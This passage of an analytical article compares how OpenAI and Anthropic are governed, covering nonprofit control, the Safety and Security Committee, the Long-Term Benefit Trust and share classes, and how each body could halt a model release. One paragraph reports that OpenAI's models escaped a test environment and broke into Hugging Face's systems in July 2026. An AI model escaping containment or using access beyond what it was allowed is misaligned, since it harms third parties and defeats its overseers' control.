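These companies show that a PBC can list its shares and raise money. They provide much less evidence about safety, because a company that makes glasses seldom has to choose between billions of dollars in revenue and a risk of mass harm. Kreps said the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

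Investors could also penalise a company for being a public benefit corporation by paying less for its shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might do so with Anthropic. The company later sold its shares above the expected price range, according to Oreskovic, so any such discount did not prevent strong demand. But nobody can observe what Anthropic would have been worth as an ordinary corporation.

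### Dropping the status

A PBC can become an ordinary corporation by amending its charter. The board must propose the amendment, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve it, unless the charter requires more. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) outlines the 2017 version of the statute, which had a section on special votes for certain amendments and mergers. The current statute requires no special vote for leaving the form. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board that would have to propose the change.

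xAI has already left the form, though under Nevada law. Musk set the company up in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, committed to a material positive impact on society and the environment. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, this required a yearly outside assessment and a public report, which is more than Delaware asks for. xAI gave up the status on 9 May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over that company's own public mission.

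Few people noticed the change at first, and xAI's lawyers were still describing the company as a benefit corporation in a court case in May 2025. The change became widely known later that year, when CNBC reported it from Nevada state records, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts. xAI did not respond to questions about the decision, and it is not known whether its investors had asked for it. A listed company could not drop the status so quietly, because US securities rules require it to send stockholders a public document before they approve a charter change.

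## Nonprofit control of OpenAI

A public benefit purpose affects a company's decisions only to the extent that its directors apply it. A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI's commercial business since 2019. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used that control to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within days.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of its six members voted for the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman, who quit the company that day. The board didn't need anyone else's consent, including that of Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the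 board.

The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Overnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Most of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, as Stokel-Walker recounts. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on.

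### Employees, Microsoft and other investors

The employees had the most direct effect. Gioino reports that nearly all of the 770 staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. If the board had ignored them, it would have kept legal control of a company with almost no employees.

Money may have been part of their motive for signing the letter. Employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a reported valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. But loyalty to Altman and anger at a board that gave almost no explanation were also reasons to sign, and the letter doesn't show how much each mattered. The sale went ahead early in 2024.

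Microsoft's job offers made the employees' threat to quit credible. The employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them there were positions for everyone. Without those offers, they would have had to find new jobs one by one, and few employers could have given them comparable compute. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued much of the work itself. Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal, and its influence came from its ability to hire the staff and supply the compute they needed.

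The part other investors played is harder to measure, because the evidence comes largely from unnamed sources, whereas the employees' letter and Microsoft's offer were public. Stokel-Walker describes "huge pressure from investors". According to press reports at the time, Thrive and other funds urged Altman's return, and some investors considered a lawsuit. The investors could not vote the directors out, and they had signed agreements that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns.

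There is good evidence that a strategic investor helped reverse the board's decision about who should run OpenAI. This is weaker evidence that investors influence safety decisions, because the board may not have been making one. The law firm WilmerHale conducted an independent review and attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

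Later testimony mostly fits that finding. At a trial in May 2026, Murati described a concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman told the same jury that there had been misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust but denied trying to deceive the board, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The two explanations overlap a little, since Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, but nobody has shown that the directors were trying to stop a particular model.

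Harvard law professor Jesse Fried draws a harsher lesson from the episode. In a paper with Idan Reiter that Gioino describes, Fried compares OpenAI's board to the independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its parent company, Unilever, had agreed to let those directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they refused to renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever lost billions in market value, then overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried argues that OpenAI's directors likewise achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed and the safety-minded directors left. His argument depends on the directors having acted for the sake of safety, which the review contradicts. The episode does show that a board with the right to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to enforce the dismissal.

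### Two kinds of stock

The October 2025 restructuring gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, 26% of the commercial company's ordinary stock and, separately, the Class N stock that lets it appoint the directors. According to OpenAI, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the ordinary stock when the deal closed, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation could sell all its ordinary stock and still choose the board, as Catherine Bracy and Orson Aguilar point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups.

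Under the California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI, the commercial company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change the article of its charter that states its mission, or its corporate governance guidelines;
- merge or sell a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other stock that votes in the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares;
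- change the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

These approvals stop investors from diluting the Foundation's control in a funding round, but the Foundation's own board can still give up that control by deciding to part with the Class N stock.

Selling its ordinary stock would still make it harder for the Foundation to protect directors from removal. A two-thirds stockholder vote can remove up to a third of the board in a year. If every ordinary share has one vote and the stakes are those at closing, the other stockholders have 74% of the votes, and about nine in ten of those votes would have to favour removal if the Foundation opposed it. If the Foundation had sold its shares to them, two in three would be enough. The Foundation would appoint the replacements, so investors could remove a director they disliked but not choose the successor.

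### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so it answers to the attorneys general of both states. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to study it. Both states agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California memorandum describe these commitments in similar terms.

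Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public mission. On safety and security issues, the charter of OpenAI's commercial company instead requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. If delaying a dangerous model would cost $3 billion, they don't have to show that the delay is worth that much.

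The rule keeps investors' returns out of the decision, but it doesn't always favour caution. Directors can still argue that a fast release serves the mission by keeping OpenAI ahead of less careful competitors.

It's also unclear how far the rule extends. Bracy objects that the company's articles leave "safety and security decisions" undefined. Not For Private Gain interprets the agreements as covering at least everything the Safety and Security Committee does, but expresses regret that they don't clearly cover other matters where money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. The rule may or may not cover a military contract or a decision to cut a safety team's computing budget. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the contract that gives the committee its powers.

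The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees model development and deployment. It can halt a release because a contract gives it what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair can't be a director of the commercial company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

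Other conditions support this oversight. The commercial company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A majority of the commercial board must be independent of management. The company must publish an annual report on its mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter.

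California also gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in its Class N rights. The memorandum gives the state no veto over these changes, so an attorney general who objected would probably have to go to court.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 omitted the word "safely" from its mission statement, although every earlier filing had included it. Critics have emphasized this change. The conditions in OpenAI's agreements with the states refer to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring left in place. Fried told Gioino that the omission was "not that consequential" because the duties to protect safety come from those agreements. That seems legally right, though the new wording may still reflect OpenAI's priorities.

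### A release the chief executive approves and the committee opposes

Suppose a new OpenAI model falls below the company's risk thresholds. The chief executive approves its release under the Preparedness Framework, but the Safety and Security Committee thinks the tests missed something and orders a halt.

On paper, the committee would prevail because the commercial company needs its approval. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework did not reflect the committee's power to stop a release because, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, before the restructuring. Anyone who wanted to lift the halt would have to persuade the committee or bypass it.

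| Who wants the release | What they could try | What stands in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | Release the model anyway | The contract with the Foundation; the commercial board could also dismiss the chief executive |
| Commercial board | Order the release | The same contract, and the duty to consider only the mission |
| Stockholders | Remove up to a third of the commercial board in a year | The Foundation appoints the replacements, and the committee belongs to the Foundation |
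| The Foundation's full board | Narrow the committee's powers or change its members | Directors' duty to the mission; California must get advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority |

The most likely way to get around the committee is through the Foundation's full board. A board can ordinarily change who sits on its committees, and this committee's authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. The memorandum requires notice to California of material changes to the committee's authority, but not of changes to its membership. Most of the board members who would vote on either change are also directors of the company that wants to release the model.

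California could respond by suing. Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also step in if the committee itself allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. State enforcement gives the public more protection than the ordinary rules for public benefit corporations, which only stockholders can enforce. But unless a judge agrees to act urgently, a court case takes much longer than releasing a model, which can be done in a day.

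The committee would also have to maintain the halt under the kind of pressure the board faced in 2023. Employees could again threaten to leave, and a large customer or supplier could side with them. The committee would start from a stronger position than the old board because it would be delaying one product instead of removing a popular leader, and it could cite a written power that two states had insisted on.

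The committee's power over releases is less useful when the danger comes before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible. The committee also oversees development, so it could have demanded tighter controls on the tests, but only if it knew about the problem. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier escapes. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

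### Whether the committee has used its power

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 to "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

Kolter runs the committee and testified under oath, so his account is good evidence that the committee is more than a formality. He did not say which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. The two requests may have come before or after the restructuring, since the committee has had its present powers since September 2024. The company accepted the requests he described, and there is no public record of the committee halting a release over the chief executive's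 objection, so that power remains untested. Management may have accepted the requests because it respects the committee, or because the committee has never asked for a delay expensive enough to fight over.

### Nine directors on two boards

The Foundation had eleven directors by November 2026, nine of whom, including Altman, also sit on the commercial company's board. The Foundation's main power is to appoint and remove that company's directors, so in practice these nine mostly supervise themselves.

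OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to keep the mission and commercial success moving together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because the directors who decide for the Foundation know the business at first hand, and two hostile boards could leave the company unable to act. But a board that can't disagree with the company provides little oversight. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors serving on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Aprill still thought the final agreement was better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She added that outsiders can't easily judge how well OpenAI is governed because it has to publish so little.

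Some directors have business interests of their own. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned stakes in it. Bret Taylor chairs both of OpenAI's boards and runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two more directors for both boards: David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY. Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website. None of this shows that a director voted against safety for personal gain, but because the commercial board judges its own members' independence, the directors it considers "independent" can include people with a commercial interest in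 OpenAI's success.

Kolter and Paul Christiano are the two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board. Both attend the commercial board's meetings as observers without a vote. Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The Foundation appointed him in September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for having a second director who serves only on its board.

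A company that wanted a compliant board would not usually appoint Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, that developers should slow down where necessary, and that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's practices. OpenAI answers doubts about its governance partly by pointing to such appointments. The Foundation said it was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

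The appointment adds expertise but changes the votes only slightly. OpenAI had earlier said that an existing director would give up a seat on the commercial board. By adding a new director instead, it met the condition without reducing the number of directors who serve on both boards. The committee may have the same imbalance as the full board. When OpenAI made it an independent committee in 2024, its members besides Kolter were D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone, all of whom now sit on both boards. If those three still serve on the committee, they could outvote Kolter and Christiano three to two.

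All the committee's members are also part-time. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. At the trial in May, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the commercial company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than critics think. But a committee without staff depends on the company it oversees to provide test results and explain them.

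### The Foundation's fortune

The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million in assets and ended the year with about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting *The New York Times*, divides the total into $140.2 billion of OpenAI stock and rights to a further $26.8 billion of shares. Those rights are probably the warrant the Foundation received in the restructuring.

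The OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets, though it had owned most of those assets for only two months. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain notes that a private foundation would have to pay out about 5% of its assets annually, or around $10 billion. The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so this rule doesn't apply to it. It has also pledged $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, but hasn't said when it will spend the money.

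This wealth creates a conflict even for directors who sit only on the Foundation's board. If delaying a model lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on paper, more than it planned to give away in a year. A director could worry about losing medical research that the money might have paid for. The mission-only rule bars the commercial board from considering stockholders' finances on safety matters, but the Foundation is itself a stockholder and would use its returns for charity.

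The Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling some of its stock. It would keep its right to appoint directors but would have fewer votes to oppose any attempt by other stockholders to remove them.

### Musk's lawsuit and the planned share offering

In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk asked a federal court for $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman from their positions, and the reversal of the October 2025 conversion. OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to hurt a competitor to his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Altman defended the result of the restructuring, telling the jury that OpenAI had created one of the world's largest nonprofits and that it had a role in protecting the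 technology.

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. The American Bazaar reported that the cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. The jury considered only timing, according to The Decoder (2026), and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld its verdict. The ruling therefore left the new structure in place without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

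Three weeks later, on 8 June, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted the paperwork for an initial public offering. According to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026), the company had not made a final decision on timing. By September, press reports suggested that the offering would happen in 2027 or sooner.

New public shares would reduce the Foundation's 26% stake but not its power to appoint directors, unless the Foundation agreed to change the Class N stock. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this power and the committee's contractual rights will survive the offering. Bracy's coalition wants the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its structure. Bracy argues that investors may not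 realise that a charity controls the company and has a duty to put its mission above the share price. She also says California has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI.

If investors do object, they could press for weaker control as a condition of buying shares. Fried predicts that if the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to go public at a reasonable valuation, the company may ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. Investors in earlier rounds got rid of the profit caps by making their funding conditional on a restructuring. Loosening the Foundation's control in the same way would require the consent of the Foundation's board, and changing the memorandum would also require California's agreement.

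## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and share classes

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of Anthropic's directors but, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, has no claim on the company's profits. Since the IPO in November 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders have controlled most other stockholder votes through their company, Founder LLC. Outside investors supply the money but have little formal power over the trust or the co-founders.

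### The design of 2023

In a trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people or for a stated purpose. Anthropic set up the LTBT in 2023 as a purpose trust, with no individual beneficiaries and a purpose that matches the public benefit purpose in Anthropic's charter. Without beneficiaries, nobody would ordinarily have a personal claim against trustees who neglected their duties. The trust agreement therefore gives the power to enforce its terms to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough.

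The trustees elect directors through the trust's Class T stock. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as "five financially disinterested members". According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a close reading of the charter on the forum LessWrong, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Neither the founders nor the investors vote on who becomes a trustee, though loops cautions that the unpublished trust agreement may contain further selection rules.

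The trust gained control of the board gradually. Through its Class T stock, it elected one director at first and a majority later, as Anthropic passed milestones based on time and fundraising. Anthropic's outside counsel, who drafted the arrangement, wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that it grants experts in AI and ethics this power "over time".

Before the IPO, holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that venture funds usually buy, also elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain matters needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board. On a seven-seat board, the trust's four directors would make up only 57%, so they could not have settled those matters alone. This gave investors formal power, but the list of matters was in a confidential agreement, and outsiders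 don't know whether any of them concerned safety.

### The five share classes

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve voting control for the co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company described the new structure in its October prospectus. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, kept the same five classes. The main change was that Anthropic would create Class E just before the IPO closed instead of at closing. The structure took effect when the offering closed three days after the filing.

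| Class | Economic rights | Votes | Holders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Full | One per share; together 49.9% of general votes while Class F exists | Public investors and the co-founders, among others |
| E | None | Only on certain limited matters | Employees other than the co-founders |
| F (one share) | None | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the seats the trust does not fill | Founder LLC |
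| N | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund |
| T (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board; no vote on general matters | Long-Term Benefit Trust |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the percentages for Classes F and T can't be added together because they apply to different elections. The trust alone votes on its four seats. The founders and the Class A holders vote on the other three and on general matters such as a merger.

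Class N stock usually converts to Class A when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Google sold its stake to a pension fund, the fund would get votes that Google never had. Those votes would come out of the 49.9% that Class A holders already share, so the sale would not reduce the founders' voting power. The Public Benefit Fund also holds Class N shares, which carry no ordinary vote. Its 846.8 million shares were worth roughly $70 billion at the IPO price, and Lichtenberg puts them at about 5% of the company.

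Founder LLC's seven members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. They decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four members therefore control it, so the Amodei siblings need two allies. Anthropic justifies this arrangement in its prospectus by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

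The seven founders hold 50.1% of the general vote but own about 9% of the company, with about 240 million Class A shares each. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their combined stake to less than 2% and leave their share of the vote unchanged. A founder who disposes of too many shares has to leave the LLC, but Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and stay. The remaining 2% would have been worth about $400 million at the IPO price.

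Ben Mann, another early leader, has no part in the LLC. He has worked at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, and the company called him a co-founder as recently as 14 October 2026. A footnote in the prospectus describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder" but excludes him from decisions about the Class F share. An Anthropic spokesperson said that his role had not changed, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

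### Trustees, directors and vacancies

In late October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Lichtenberg names them as:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in June;
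- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October.

Anthropic (2026) also announced a fifth trustee in January, former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, but he was no longer on the list of trustees by October.

The board has seven seats, and it too had gaps as the IPO approached.

| Who elects the seats | Directors |
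| --- | --- |
| The trust, through Class T (four seats) | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; one seat vacant on 7 October 2026 |
| Founder LLC and Class A holders (three seats) | Dario Amodei; Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board; one director whom Anthropic had not named by late September |

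The trust's vacancy dates from May 2026, when Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, resigned after two years. loops presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest. His resignation left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, so for at least four months the trust was entitled to a board majority but did not have one. During that time, Dario Amodei could break tied board votes, because the charter gave that power to the chief executive if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

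The new structure eliminated the preferred stockholders' separate board seat. Founder LLC now has the larger say in filling all three seats that the trust doesn't control, so the IPO reduced investors' formal power over the board, although it brought in many more investors.

In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, also identifies Hastings as the lead independent director. The trust elected both committee members, so the committee doesn't depend on the founders' votes. OpenAI's safety committee has a contract that lets it halt a release, but Anthropic is not known to have given its committee any comparable right.

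Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, a term for companies in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq excuses such companies from some requirements about independent directors. According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and it uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. The independent trust's power thus allows one of Anthropic's top executives to sit on a committee that would otherwise consist of independent directors. She can't choose the trust's directors from that seat, since the trust elects them itself.

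### When public stockholders oppose the founders

Suppose the board delays a profitable model, and every public stockholder wants Dario Amodei off the board as a result. They can vote on his seat, though not on the delay. He would keep his seat, because Founder LLC would cast 50.1% of the votes for him and the public stockholders could cast at most 49.9% against him.

The founders have more than 50.1% of the vote because they also vote their own Class A shares. They own about 9% of all the company's stock, so they must own at least 9% of Class A, which adds more than four percentage points. If all seven vote together, they have at least 54% of the total vote. Issuing more Class A shares would dilute the added percentage points but not the 50.1%. Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

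Even if public investors won all three elections, the trust would still fill the other four seats. Investors campaigning for faster releases would therefore need the support of directors they can't elect or remove.

Investors can still affect the company in less formal ways. If many of them sold their shares in protest, the price would fall, so the company would raise less money from new stock and employees' shares would be worth less. Investors could also sue over how the company balances profit and public benefit, within the limits Delaware places on such cases. None of this would remove a director, but a board might give it some weight when deciding how long a delay should last.

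### When the founders cannot agree

If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are generally cast in proportion to the Class A vote. With seven founders, a yes-or-no question produces a majority unless someone abstains. Deadlock is more likely if one founder leaves, because the other six could split evenly, or if the founders are choosing among several candidates, because none might get four votes.

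For example, six founders could split evenly over a board candidate who wants faster releases, while the candidate receives 60% of the Class A votes.

| | For the candidate | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class A (49.9% of the total) | 29.9% | 20.0% |
| Class F (50.1% of the total) | 30.1% | 20.0% |
| Result | 60% | 40% |

The Class F share adds votes to both sides without changing the result, so Class A holders decide the election. The founders can vote their own Class A shares, like all other Class A holders. Strategic investors with only Class N stock cannot vote.

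The rule gives the founders a good reason to settle their differences privately. Public investors would have the most influence when the company's leaders were divided, and a serious disagreement over safety is one of the likelier causes of such a division. Even then, the investors' power would be limited to the three seats and general stockholder matters.

### When fewer than three founders remain

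A founder leaves the LLC by dying, quitting or selling too many shares, and can also be removed for "cause", according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share goes away once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days.

Reuters describes the trigger as two or fewer "co-founders or their successors", followed by a transition period. Dina reports that the founders may name successors in a confidential, ranked list. If successors count towards the minimum, as Reuters indicates, the Class F share could outlast the careers of all seven founders. Public investors would then be bound by the votes of people whose names they did not know when they bought their shares.

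When Class F ends, Class A holders will decide general matters and elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so stockholders who wanted to replace several directors might have to win elections in more than one year. KSL notes that large US companies have mostly moved towards electing every director annually instead.

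The Class T share does not expire. Once enough founders have gone, the trust would be the most powerful body in the company, because it would still elect a majority of the board and no single group would hold most of the general votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

### Who can change or end the trust

Published accounts of this question conflict, mostly because Anthropic changed the rules between them.

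The 2023 design included what Anthropic called a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained board seats. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference, gives the threshold before November 2025 as 75% of the voting power, but its own check found that figure only partly right. The 75% vote was one of two routes, and the other relied on majorities of founders' and preferred stock. The count also excluded non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own Class T shares, so an investor that held only non-voting stock could not help reach 75%.

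loops then read the charter as Anthropic had amended it in September 2026 and found nothing in it that let stockholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to become ordinary common stock, but only if the trust consented and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. loops inferred that any way of dissolving the trust against its will must be in the trust agreement. The inference is sensible, though it doesn't establish that such a provision existed at that date or how large a vote it required.

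Three weeks later, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The creation of Class E supports this reading. Employees received a separate class that votes only on a few matters, which Popular AI calls "specified protections". Mowshowitz's reading and loops's describe different documents, since loops had expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the IPO.

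| Period | Who could change or end the trust's powers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 to November 2025 | Stockholders, by 75% of a defined set of votes or by a second route involving founders' and preferred stock | Longterm Wiki |
| From November 2025 | A larger stockholder supermajority, under the 2023 plan | Anthropic's 2023 design |
| September 2026 charter | No override in the charter itself; converting Class T stock needed the trust's consent | loops |
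| Since the IPO in November 2026 | The founders and employees acting together | Mowshowitz |

The last row is the best guide to the current structure because it rests on the document that describes it. In 2023 critics worried that investors might override the trust. The founders and employees can now do so, apparently without needing Amazon, Google or a mutual fund. But many employees own ordinary stock as well as their Class E votes, so they would lose money too if a long delay hurt the share price.

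As of 7 October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The trust appears to be a party to the voting agreement, which loops thinks could bind it to choose directors in certain ways. loops expected that the IPO might make both documents public, but press reports on the prospectus have relied on Anthropic's description of the trust, not on the text of either agreement. Without that text, outsiders can't fully check who may amend the trust or whether the trustees have promised to support particular candidates.

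Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its position. It wrote in the prospectus that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that if the Class T stock passed to someone who did not share the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Those provisions offer weaker protection than the trust because they leave directors wide discretion.

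### When the trust wants a release stopped

If Anthropic's managers and all seven founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, the trustees could not order a halt. According to Popular AI, Anthropic explicitly states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can give advice and choose directors.

The trustees would presumably begin by talking to the four directors they had elected. If all four agreed that the model was too dangerous, they could outvote the other three, tell management to wait, and replace the chief executive if he refused. But directors can't simply follow the trustees' instructions, and one who had studied the test results might honestly conclude that the safeguards were adequate.

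The trustees could then remove that director and elect another. The share structure gives the founders no way to prevent this, because the Class F share has no vote on the trust's four seats. But the trustees might not act quickly enough, since a company can release a model in a day and the trust went more than four months without replacing Kreps. Trustees who expected a dispute would need to have a willing candidate ready.

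If an empty seat left only three trust-elected directors, the board might split three against three on the release. If the tie-breaking rule from the earlier charter still applied after the IPO, Dario Amodei would cast the deciding vote and the release would go ahead.

The trustees would also have to know about the problem early enough. The September charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. loops thinks this was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors. But an ordinary product launch may not have required notice, because selling access to a model is different from transferring it to another organisation.

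If the trust's directors did stop the release, the founders would need the employees' help to overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees now have formal votes, and they could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. If they sided with the trust, the founders' 50.1% would not be enough to overturn the halt. Public stockholders have no obvious formal role in this dispute.

There is no public record of the trust removing a director over a safety decision, or of its directors blocking a release the founders wanted.

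### Criticisms of the trust

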